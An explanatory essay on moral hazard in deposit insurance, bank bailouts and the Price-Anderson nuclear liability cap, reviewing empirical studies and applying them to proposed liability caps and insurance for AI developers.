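Suppose a bank holds 100 in assets. Depositors supplied 95, and the owners supplied the other 5, which is the bank's capital. The bank can make a safe loan that turns the 100 into 102, or take a bet with equal chances of leaving it with 120 or 80. The deposits pay no interest, and an insurer guarantees them for free.

| | Safe loan | Bet wins | Bet loses | Bet on average |
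|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets at the end | 102 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Depositors receive | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Owners receive | 7 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The bet returns 2 less than the loan on average, but it raises the owners' expected payout from 7 to 12.5. They keep the whole gain if the bet wins but lose only their 5 if it loses, because the insurer pays the other 15.

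Uninsured depositors who knew the bank was going to bet would lend it 95 only in return for a promise of 110, since half the time it would have just 80 to repay them. The owners would then receive 10 if the bet won and nothing if it lost, an average of 5, so they would do better with the safe loan. Economists call this pressure from lenders market discipline. It works only if depositors can tell what the bank is doing, and insurance removes their reason to find out.

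Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated such a guarantee as a put option, the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. When the bet loses, the owners in effect sell the insurer assets worth 80 for 95. If V is the final value of the bank's assets and D is what it owes depositors, the guarantee pays D − V when V is less than D, and nothing otherwise.

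An option like this becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread out, because the holder uses it only when things go badly. If a bet leaves the bank with either 110 or 90, the guarantee is worth 2.5. If the outcomes are 140 or 60, the guarantee is worth 17.5, although the average outcome is still 100.

A real bank's assets can end up at many values, so Merton used Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's option-pricing formula. For a bank with 100 in assets and 95 in deposits, the formula gives a one-year guarantee a value of about 0.4 if the standard deviation of the assets' yearly return is 5 percent, and about 1.9 if it is 10 percent. An insurer that charges the same price to banks with different levels of risk gives the riskier bank a larger subsidy, and any of these banks can increase its subsidy by taking more risk.

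### Depositors who stopped watching

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure bank deposits. Only state-chartered banks could join, because the Supreme Court ruled that national banks, which had federal charters, could not. Insured and uninsured banks therefore did business in the same places and depended on the same harvests.

*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) used this division to separate the effect of insurance from that of local conditions. It compared changes in insured banks with changes in national banks in the same states, then adjusted for any difference between state and national banks' changes in neighbouring states without insurance. The data covered almost 11,000 banks between 1900 and 1920, including insured banks in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

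Insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31 percent and its loans by about 25 percent relative to the comparison banks. It also lowered the share of the bank's assets held as cash by 3.5 percentage points and its ratio of capital to assets by 2.6 points, which left less to absorb losses. Depositors at insured banks had stopped paying attention to these risks. Uninsured state banks attracted fewer deposits if they had lent out more of their assets or held more foreclosed property, and more deposits if they had more capital, but these factors made almost no difference at insured banks.

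The timing suggests that insurance caused the change. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but the insurance took effect only after further laws, in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. Deposits at their state banks jumped only once the insurance was in effect, so whatever led the states to pass the 1909 laws did not raise deposits by itself.

Insured banks took the most risk where the potential gains were largest. Crop prices nearly doubled between 1914 and 1919 because the First World War cut world supply, and insured banks in counties that grew the affected crops lent heavily to expanding farmers. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute between one third and two thirds of the effects of insurance to these local booms. A guarantee could therefore look harmless for years if banks had few tempting risks to take.

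This may help explain why an unpublished paper by Felipe Aldunate found that the same kind of insurance increased deposits but had no effect on risk-taking or failures. Aldunate compared three pairs of states one year before and one year after insurance began. Calomiris and Jaremski think the sample was too small and the wartime boom distorted the comparison. In their own estimates, the effects generally grew over several years, so Aldunate may also have measured them too early.

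Crop prices collapsed after 1920, and all the state insurance funds stopped operating before the decade ended. Depositors lost money in every system except the one in Texas.

A larger and more credible insurer might have done better. Deposit insurance is mainly meant to prevent runs, in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. A run can destroy even a sound bank by forcing it to sell its assets quickly at low prices. The American funds had no state guarantee, so they could not reassure depositors once losses mounted.

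*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) used the 2008 financial crisis to test the effects of stronger deposit insurance, studying 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries. One measure of risk was how far a bank's returns would have to fall, compared with their usual swings, to wipe out its capital. The study classified countries by the insurance they had in 2003, so that emergency guarantees issued during the crisis would not distort the results.

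From 2004 to 2006, banks in countries with deposit insurance were riskier than banks elsewhere. From 2007 to 2009, they were safer. The harm in the calm years outweighed the benefit in the crisis, even though crisis years made up half the period. Since crises are normally much rarer, the average effect over a longer period would probably be worse. But these results measure only how risky banks were, and a country might accept somewhat riskier banks in most years to avoid a single disastrous run. Countries that choose to insure deposits may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

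### Expecting a rescue

Deposit insurance usually pays depositors after a bank fails. A bailout keeps the bank in business, so its owners and managers may keep something they would otherwise have lost. Researchers can't measure how bailouts affect risk-taking by checking whether rescued banks took more risk, because only banks in trouble need rescuing, and some of them were just unlucky.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, estimated how likely the authorities were to rescue each German bank if it got into trouble. They used factors such as regional politics, which influenced whether a bank was rescued but, they argued, did not otherwise affect how much risk it took. They found that banks with better prospects of rescue got into trouble more often. Raising a bank's expected chance of rescue by two standard deviations, from well below average to well above it, increased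 its probability of official distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

That is an increase of more than 40% due to the expectation of help alone. This estimate relies on the claim about politics. It would be too high if a weak local economy made politicians more willing to rescue banks and also made borrowers more likely to default.

In the American rescue of 2008, the government invested $205 billion in 707 financial firms through the Capital Purchase Program. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) used company filings to identify which listed banks had applied and which were approved. The government approved 329 of the 416 applicants in their sample. They compared these banks with rejected banks in similar financial condition, and used records of individual mortgage applications to check that any difference came from the banks' decisions and not from a change in who was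 applying for loans.

Approved banks did not lend noticeably more than rejected ones, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large compared with the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to rejected banks' rate. They also put more money into risky securities and less into safe ones such as government bonds. Overall, their risk of default rose by 21 percent relative to rejected banks' risk, even though the new capital should have made them safer.

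Some banks approved for bailout money never took it, and they increased their risk by about as much as those that did. So neither the money nor the conditions attached to it can be the main explanation for the increase. Duchin and Sosyura think approval signalled that the government would probably protect the bank again. Rejection sent the opposite signal, and the share of riskier mortgages in rejected banks' new lending fell. Part of the gap between approved and rejected banks may therefore reflect greater caution at banks that had learned not to expect government protection.

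The government might have approved banks for bailouts that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by using banks' ties to politicians on the finance committees of the House of Representatives, which affected approval, and reached similar conclusions. Their main sample covers only a short period after the rescue and leaves out 17 of the largest institutions, though adding those institutions back made little difference. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covered 1980 to 2014 and also found that bailouts encouraged the rescued institutions to take risks.

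Rescues can also affect banks that receive no help. The economists Hett and Schmidt used the relationship between the prices of a firm's debt and its shares to estimate how closely investors were responding to the firm's risk. This response weakened after the American authorities arranged a rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. It almost disappeared after another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, failed and governments responded by supporting much of the remaining industry. The change was greatest at investment banks and large institutions, and companies outside finance showed nothing comparable.

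### When a guarantee makes a bank more careful

If a bank fails, its owners lose the profits it would have earned in the future. The value of those profits to the owners is called charter value, after the licence that allows a bank to operate. In the example, let F be the charter value. The safe loan gives the owners 7 + F, and the bet gives them 12.5 + F/2 because the bank has an even chance of failing. The owners therefore prefer the loan if F is greater than 11, even with free deposit insurance.

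In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) sought to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the 1980s. He argued that competition had reduced banks' charter value, the value of their future business, so owners had less to lose and banks took more risk with less capital. In his view, the insurance had always rewarded risk-taking, but banks had held back because their existing business was too profitable to endanger.

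A guarantee can itself raise charter value by letting a bank borrow more cheaply and making it more likely to survive to earn future profits. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, show that this "value effect" can outweigh moral hazard if a central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe recession. In the example, suppose the risk of recession reduces F, the value of the bank's future business, to 10. The owners take the bet, which is worth 17.5 to them, over the loan, which is worth 17. If a promise of help in recessions raises F to 14, the loan is worth 21 and the bet 19.5, so they choose the loan.

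The promise has this effect only if it excludes banks that fail because of their own bets. That may be hard to arrange, since many bad bets also fail during a recession. The central bank must also keep its word to let the other banks fail. Dam and Koetter assume that German regulators could not commit to this, because a regulator will save a bank that is too big to fail whatever it announced beforehand.

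*Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) argues that protecting a bank from the effects of other banks' failures gives it more reason to be careful. Without that protection, a bank gains little from being careful if other banks' failures are likely to ruin it anyway. The effect is strongest when failures spread easily and a rescue leaves the bank's owners with little profit, so the paper recommends rescues that are effective but not generous.

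German savings banks should show which effect is stronger in practice, because they lost their government guarantees without a financial crisis that would have made the effect harder to isolate. Private banks had complained that the guarantees gave savings banks an unfair advantage, and in July 2001 a European legal case ended with an agreement to phase out the guarantees. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) links data on the savings banks to data on their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the agreement, the banks cut off their riskiest borrowers and tightened their standards for new ones. The average borrower's score for financial soundness improved by 7.5 percent, and the average loan shrank by 17 percent.

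Gropp and colleagues found no such change at German banks that had never had the guarantee, where borrowers tended to become riskier as the economy weakened. The savings banks that had been riskiest, and so had benefited most from the guarantee, changed the most. They also began to change well before July 2005, when new borrowing lost its protection entirely. Local governments own these banks, so moral hazard seems to have arisen even without private shareholders hoping to profit if the risks paid off.

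But *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the same savings banks took more risk. It attributes the rise in their borrowing costs to higher costs at the Landesbanken, the regional state banks to which they were linked, and not to more watchful lenders. The higher costs reduced the savings banks' charter value, which led them to take more risk. Gropp and colleagues have the advantage of having observed who received the loans. Still, researchers disagree about the direction of the effect even after such a clean policy change, so the average effect of guarantees on banks is a poor guide to what any particular guarantee will do.

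### Premiums, capital rules and supervision

In principle, an insurer could stop the gambling by charging for it. If it charged the bank in the example a premium of 7.5 for taking the bet and nothing for making the loan, the owners would expect to keep only 5 from the bet and would choose the loan. A flat premium would not change their choice, because they would pay it either way.

The American state funds charged their members a small fraction of their deposits each year and could demand more, up to a limit, when banks failed. Careful banks were therefore paying for careless ones, and many left. Where membership was compulsory, they could leave by switching to a national charter. In Kansas, where membership was voluntary, at least 35 percent of state banks stayed out, and these banks had more capital than those that joined. The funds therefore lost the members best able to pay for other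 banks' failures.

Insurance also increased risk-taking less in Kansas than in the two states where it was compulsory. Calomiris and Jaremski suggest that Kansas banks had less opportunity to take risks at safer banks' expense, because the safer banks could refuse to join.

Premiums based on risk would be fairer, but the insurer has to observe the risk. Duchin and Sosyura cite a 1986 model by the economist George Kanatas in which the insurer adjusts premiums after periodic reviews, and banks reduce their risk before each review and increase it afterwards. Anginer and colleagues also note the criticism that governments may lack the information, resources or incentives to set the right price. None of the studies above measures what happened when an insurer moved from flat to risk-based premiums, so the case for risk-based premiums here rests on theory.

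Capital rules make owners risk more of their own money. In the example, with charter value left out, the owners would prefer the safe loan if they had supplied more than 16 of the bank's 100 in assets. But a rule has to define how much capital is enough for a given amount of risk, and banks can exploit the definition. The insured state banks kept their capital close to the legal minimum. After the 2008 rescue, approved banks' ratio of capital to assets rose by 14 percent relative to that of rejected banks, but they also became more likely to default. They mostly moved to riskier loans and securities within the same regulatory categories, so they looked safer by the official ratios.

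The evidence on supervision is more encouraging. Anginer and colleagues grouped countries by how much power bank supervisors had to take actions such as replacing a bank's managers. Where supervisors had more power, full deposit insurance did not increase the danger that banks posed to the whole financial system before the crisis, and it reduced that danger during it. Where they had less, full insurance made the system more fragile in both periods. Countries with powerful supervisors may also have had other advantages, such as better courts, which could explain some of the difference.

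*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), the working paper behind Dam and Koetter's article, tested individual measures and found that action against a bank's managers, such as dismissal, weakened the link between expected rescue and risk-taking. Financial penalties weakened it less, and warnings and restrictions on a bank's business did not weaken it. A manager who expects the bank to survive a failed bet may still avoid the bet if failure could lead to dismissal.

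How a bank is rescued may matter for the same reason. Duchin and Sosyura contrast the American program, where approval suggested that a bank was healthy or important, with compulsory injections of capital into Germany's weakest banks. A German bank that received capital could infer that the authorities considered it a problem and would be watching it. Berger and colleagues, whom they cite, found that these banks generally took less risk afterwards. This is compatible with Dam and Koetter's result, because a bank may take more risk when it expects help and less once help has arrived with close supervision.

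### How far AI developers resemble banks

The owners of banks and of AI developers keep the gains from a risk but can escape part of the losses, which then fall on other people. At a bank, those people include depositors, who chose the bank, lent it money and can ask for it back. But someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted attack has usually lent the developer nothing, so they have no money to withdraw.

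A developer that could not pay for all the harm it did already has something like Merton's option, because in a disaster it could hand over everything it owned and leave its victims to bear the remaining losses. Those victims can't charge the developer for bearing this risk, as uninsured depositors would charge a bank. Compensating them for what the developer couldn't pay therefore removes no discipline, whereas insuring depositors does. Because victims can't charge for the risk, an insurer that set the developer's premiums according to it might add discipline, as Trout hopes.

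The people who finance a developer are a closer match for depositors. A company that lends for a data centre might ask about safety if it thought a disaster could bankrupt the developer, but it would have less reason to ask if it thought the government might rescue the developer. Lenders may not ask much now anyway, since it is uncertain whether victims could win in court. Hett and Schmidt's finding that discipline did not weaken at non-financial companies suggests investors expected governments to save banks in particular. Developers would become more like banks in this respect if investors came to see them as too important to fail, a possibility that politicians and executives have already argued about.

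If that happened, the studies of bailouts would be more relevant than those of deposit insurance. Dam and Koetter found that banks responded to the chance of rescue even when no one had promised it, and American banks that were approved for bailout money but took none behaved like those that took it. However, those banks had seen governments save similar banks. No government has yet rescued a major AI developer after a disaster, so developers have less reason to expect a rescue.

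Guaranteeing an AI developer also has less benefit than guaranteeing a bank. A bank run itself causes damage, which deposit insurance can prevent by reassuring depositors, but an AI model does not become more dangerous when the people it might harm lose confidence in its developer. Rescuing the developer might keep useful services running, but it would not stop the harm that made the rescue necessary.

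Charter value could make AI developers either more or less cautious. A developer that expects large profits for years has a strong reason to avoid a disaster that would end them, though Keeley's account implies that competition weakens this reason by reducing those expected profits. A race also makes caution risky for the business. Suppose that choosing the safe loan gave the bank in the example a 50% chance of losing its future business to a faster competitor. The loan would then be worth 7 + F/2 and the bet 12.5 + F/2, so the owners would take the bet however valuable that business was.

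Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski's argument may also apply to AI, because one developer's accident could damage the reputation of the others. Protecting careful developers from the consequences might give them more reason to stay careful. But the approved American banks increased their risk mainly through assets exposed to the economy as a whole, which tend to fail together. Governments find it hardest to refuse help when many firms fail at once, so developers hoping for rescue might also prefer risks that their competitors were taking.

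The insured banks of the farm belt took most of their extra risk during a boom, when a successful gamble paid unusually well. Companies competing to release the most capable AI models may have even more to gain. Even if a guarantee for developers seemed harmless in a quiet period, it might still lead them to take more risk when the potential rewards were large.

Most of the bank evidence concerns loss-shifting nets, so it does not show how developers would respond to harm-reducing ones.

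Researchers could not easily repeat these studies with AI companies, either. A bank can buy riskier securities within days, and it reports its accounts every quarter. Germany had thousands of banks, about 8 percent of which got into serious trouble each year, so Dam and Koetter had many cases to study. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and none has yet caused a catastrophe.

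Training a more dangerous model usually takes a developer months, but weakening a filter or giving more people access is much faster. Outsiders have no agreed measure of how much risk these changes add. Duchin and Sosyura could detect a change that did not show up in the official ratios because they had records of individual mortgage applications, including rejected ones. There is no similar public record of the models developers decided not to release or the tests they decided not to run.

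## Evidence from nuclear power: the Price-Anderson Act

A nuclear accident, like an AI disaster, would mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the company that caused it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the largest risks from AI, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. The Price-Anderson Act has given American nuclear operators a loss-shifting safety net since 1957 by limiting what they must pay after an accident. Their record may help predict how AI developers would respond to a liability cap.

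### How the Act works

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, the companies were confident that a major accident would not happen but could not rule one out, and the possible damages were far more than they or their insurers could pay. They told Congress that they would leave the industry unless it limited their liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which was meant to protect the public and encourage the industry.

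At first, operators had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was about $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at the resulting $560 million. In 1966, Congress made operators give up their legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove fault. In 1975, it began to replace the government's share with retrospective premiums, which the owners of all reactors owe after an accident at any one of them.

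According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site has $500 million of private insurance, for which the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025. If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of the 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if that is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the resulting cap at about $16.3 billion per accident. In 2024, Congress extended the Act to cover reactors licensed up to the end of 2065, and covered reactors stay covered for as long as they operate.

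The Act also channels liability to the operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the operator's cover pays the victims, so the supplier doesn't need nuclear insurance of its own.

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $20 billion of harm to the public. The site's insurer pays $500 million, the owners of the 95 reactors together pay about $15.8 billion, and Congress has to decide whether to cover the remaining $3.7 billion. If the company that caused the accident owns only that reactor, its share of the $15.8 billion is about $166 million, less than 1 percent of the harm, and it can spread the payments over more than six years.

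### Government contractors and small reactors

Unlike commercial operators, contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy do not pay for one another's accidents. The department covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion, so taxpayers would pay any damages. On its own, this arrangement would give a contractor no financial reason to worry about harming the public.

Congress has added penalties to make up for the Act's protection of Department of Energy contractors from liability. The department can fine contractors that break its safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for breaking them knowingly and wilfully. Nonprofit contractors can't be fined more than the management fees they earn under the contract. These penalties can work before anyone gets hurt, because they punish unsafe conduct rather than harm, but they depend on inspectors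 noticing the violations. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended keeping the contractors' protection "unchanged and undiminished".

The government also bears some of the risk from small commercial reactors. Those below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums and need at most $74 million of insurance. The government pays for any harm above the insured amount, up to the $560 million limit on their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists several planned reactors of this size, including an 80-megawatt one in Texas. A small reactor can release less radioactive material than a large one, which is a reason to require less insurance, but some of the least tested designs would have the most government backing. Their owners would also have no financial stake in the safety of other plants.

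### The charge of irresponsibility

In 1973, an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina sued to overturn the Act. They won at first. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina held that the Act "tends to encourage irresponsibility in matters of safety and environmental protection".

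The judge accepted that a meltdown would be a "devastating blow" to the finances of even a large power company, which gave it a reason to build carefully. But a low cap on the company's liability would still tend to weaken its efforts to protect the public. The cap applied even if the company had caused the accident through gross negligence or on purpose. The judge also rejected a comparison with the treaty that limited airlines' liability on international flights, because people who live near a nuclear plant can't avoid the risk the way passengers can by not flying.

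In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It rejected the charge of irresponsibility because the cap did not weaken the government's review of applications to build and run nuclear plants, and because the power company itself would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" in an accident and might go bankrupt. The Court only had to decide whether Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally, so it did not try to measure the cap's effect on safety.

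The first reason depends on how well the licensing system works. In July 2026, after Congress asked it to license and regulate plants more efficiently, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes the revision as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Faster reviews need not be less rigorous, but if they are, the cap will stay in place even though one of the Court's reasons for tolerating it has weakened.

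The second reason is persuasive for nuclear power, because an accident bad enough to harm the public would usually also wreck the reactor. AI developers don't have the same incentive to be careful. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the model still works, and the developer can keep selling it unless a court, a regulator or its customers intervene.

Both courts also accepted that the Act had probably led companies to build and run more plants, though the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the cap made operators careless. The plaintiffs could sue only if the Act was responsible for the plants that would harm them. The district court found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke Power could not complete or run the two plants without the Act, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand. A cap on AI developers' liability could similarly lead them to release models they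 otherwise would not, even if it made them no less careful about each release.

Much of the evidence for this effect came from companies that wanted Congress to renew the Act. Duke Power's vice president, W. S. Lee, testified that he would recommend going ahead without it, but that suppliers and investors might refuse to take part. One maker of very small parts said it would probably stop bidding for nuclear work. Without the Act, a company that sold a plant a few thousand dollars' worth of parts could have faced claims for an entire disaster, so channelling liability to the operator may have mattered as much as capping it.

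*Capping Environmental Liability*, by Heyes and Liston-Heyes, quotes a Canadian power company executive who called a similar cap a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau plant. The paper also suggests that the extra reactors might have been good for society, because coal plants left more harm uncompensated. In most of the paper's scenarios, the accident risk that Canadian nuclear operators did not pay for came to less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A 1992 study put the uncompensated harm from the coal plants of Ontario's main power company at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

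### How large is the subsidy?

A liability cap saves a nuclear operator the cost of insuring against harm above the cap. Economists call this saving a subsidy, and its size roughly indicates how much the cap could weaken the operator's incentive to be careful. They have to estimate the subsidy because insurers don't sell unlimited nuclear coverage.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued the subsidy from the liability cap at $60 million per reactor per year when the cap was $560 million, and at $21 million after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988. They inferred how much insurers expected to pay from the premium for the first $160 million of cover, and took the probability of a worst-case accident from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate. They fitted a curve to both to estimate the probability of accidents of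 every other size, then used the curve to calculate the expected harm above the cap.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that the original article had misread the insurance policies. The insurer would pay the first $160 million of harm from any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the premium covered only accidents with total harm below $160 million. The premium, after overheads, should equal the expected value of the harm capped at $160 million. Part of the premium therefore covered rare, very large accidents, so smaller ones had to be less likely than Dubin and Rothwell had calculated. That lowered the whole curve, and the estimated subsidy fell to $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

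The corrected figures still depend on assumptions about accidents that have never happened. Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated the subsidy for a Canadian reactor with a liability cap of C$75 million, using ten combinations of worst-case harm and probability, all within the range of expert opinion. Their estimates ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year.

In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office compared the premium for full cover with the premium for the $10 billion of cover then required, and concluded that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Rothwell concluded in a separate article that there had been no direct subsidy. Even without the Act, a company would never pay for the worst accidents, because it would buy what insurance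 it could and go bankrupt if the damages were larger.

The budget office compared the Act with full insurance, while Rothwell compared it with bankruptcy. Full insurance is the right comparison for measuring how much uncompensated risk the public bears. Bankruptcy is the better one for judging moral hazard, because a liability cap doesn't make a company less afraid of losses it could never have paid.

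The lower estimates leave little room for moral hazard at each plant, even compared with full insurance. Suppose a precaution made accidents of every size 10% less likely. By Heyes and Liston-Heyes's estimate for the period after 1988, about $230,000 a year of its benefit would come from preventing harm above the liability cap, which the operator has no financial reason to consider. By Dubin and Rothwell's estimate, the amount would be $2.1 million a year.

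### What happened after Three Mile Island

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident remains the costliest in the Act's history for insurers, who paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They had $140 million available, so the payments neither reached the cap nor triggered the retrospective premiums.

The plant's owner lost more than ten times what the public received, which supports the Supreme Court's second argument. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, report that the owner arranged to borrow up to $412 million, largely to replace the lost electricity, and faced a cleanup bill of about $1 billion. A second, undamaged reactor at the site did not restart until October 1985, and state regulators would not let the company earn a return on it until then.

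The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later worried that an owner might be unable to afford such a cleanup, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. That insurance protects the public, but it also reduces the owner's losses from an accident, and the Court had relied on those losses to keep owners careful.

The terms of the property insurance may make up for this. Its only provider is a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect plants and spread good practice. When one company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer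 lost their jobs.

That account comes from a 1996 book by Joseph Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*. The title reflects the industry's belief that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Trout attributes INPO's success to this shared dependence on public trust, pressure from other companies, and the constant threat of government action.

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the $500 million liability policies, sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to operators. In 1987, it could lower a plant's premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent based on its safety record. The largest discount on an average premium of about $800,000 would have saved a plant about $160,000 a year. New safety equipment could cost millions, so premiums alone gave operators little reason to buy it.

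### Why equal premiums do little for safety

Retrospective premiums give companies even less reason to improve safety, as Dubin and Rothwell showed with a model. After Three Mile Island, regulators required plants to install new safety systems, such as displays that summarise a reactor's condition in an emergency, but set no general deadline. Companies could save money by waiting because the equipment became cheaper as more plants bought it. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the systems would cut a reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident from 0.03 to 0.027 percent, then calculated how long a company would wait to install them.

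| Retrospective premium per reactor | Wait if every owner pays the same | Wait if plants with the systems pay 30 percent less |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.8 years | 3.6 years |
| $65 million | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $105 million | 3.4 years | 0.5 years |

Raising the premium from $5 million to $65 million, which is close to what Congress did the next year, shortened the wait by less than three months. Making the premium depend on safety had a much larger effect. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident somewhere is about 3 percent a year, and one company's precautions hardly change it, so at a premium of $65 million, installing the systems lowers the company's expected payment by only about $2,000 a year. A 30 percent discount for installing them would save the company $19.5 million after an accident at *any* plant, or about $585,000 a year on average.

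The model depends on assumed costs and probabilities. In a separate study of one of these systems, Dubin and Rothwell found that companies installed it sooner if their plants had more equipment failures and operating errors. They take this as a sign that companies respond to the risk of an accident. Congress nevertheless kept the premiums equal, and they still are.

### Did plants become safer?

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of unplanned outages at nuclear plants fell after Three Mile Island. Most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. Plants therefore became more reliable while the liability cap was in force, but over the same period regulators tightened safety rules and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began its inspections.

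Beginning in the late 1990s, power companies whose prices the government regulated sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that competed to sell electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the plants that were sold with changes at those that were not, and found that safety improved after a sale. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, a summary for general readers, Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, because a reactor that shuts down has no electricity to sell.

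Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. After they corrected problems with the data and methods, the estimated effect of selling a plant was much smaller and less statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that the sales did not make plants more dangerous. Because the Act protected both old and new owners, the comparison shows how owners responded to competition, not to the Act's liability cap.

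No study of American reactors has had a good way to isolate the effect of the liability cap, because the cap has protected every commercial plant since the industry began. By contrast, when Germany's savings banks lost their guarantees, researchers could compare them with private banks that had never had any. Congress raised the nuclear cap about tenfold in 1988, but it did so for every operator at once, while stricter rules and INPO's inspections were also changing how plants worked. Whatever the cap was, an operator that neglected safety could also lose its licence, its reputation among other operators or the use of its reactor.

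The cap may have had no effect on care, or it may have reduced care while these other pressures more than offset the reduction. Plants became more reliable, so a liability cap does not always make an industry more careless over time. But the same cap could have a worse effect on an industry without those pressures.

### A cap higher than a firm can pay

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar system for AI. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They alone would be liable, they would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what they owed. Trout answers the moral-hazard objection with Rothwell's point about bankruptcy. A cap well above what a firm could pay does not reduce its incentive to be careful, and compulsory insurance gives victims more than they would get from a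 bankrupt firm.

This reasoning holds for the earlier example of a developer with $100 billion in assets, but developers differ in size and can grow quickly. Trout suggests that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, yet some technology companies have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a developer with $500 billion could earn $3 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $400 billion in harm. Without a cap, its expected cost is $4 billion, so it waits. A $200 billion cap halves that cost, so it releases the model. To prevent this, the cap would have to exceed what the richest developer could pay, and lawmakers would have to keep raising it as developers grow. Congress left the nuclear cap at $560 million for more than twenty years, though the law now requires an adjustment for inflation every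 five years.

Trout argues that a very high cap would not increase care, but expects that an even higher one would "simply lower activity levels". Less activity means fewer reactors for a nuclear operator, but for an AI developer it could mean releasing fewer dangerous models, which is one aim of a policy of caution. Trout sees such a reduction as a drawback because advanced AI could also bring large benefits to people other than the developer.

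### Who would set the cap and pay the claims

The nuclear cap never followed Trout's rule. Congress based it on how much insurance operators could buy and how much the government, and later the other operators, would add, without trying to set it above what a company could pay or what an accident might cost. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

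If Congress based a cap for AI on available insurance, it might set the cap close to $20 billion, the most coverage that Trout later estimated a single company could buy. The expected cost to the developer with $100 billion in assets would then be $0.2 billion instead of $1 billion, which would remove most of its financial reason to wait.

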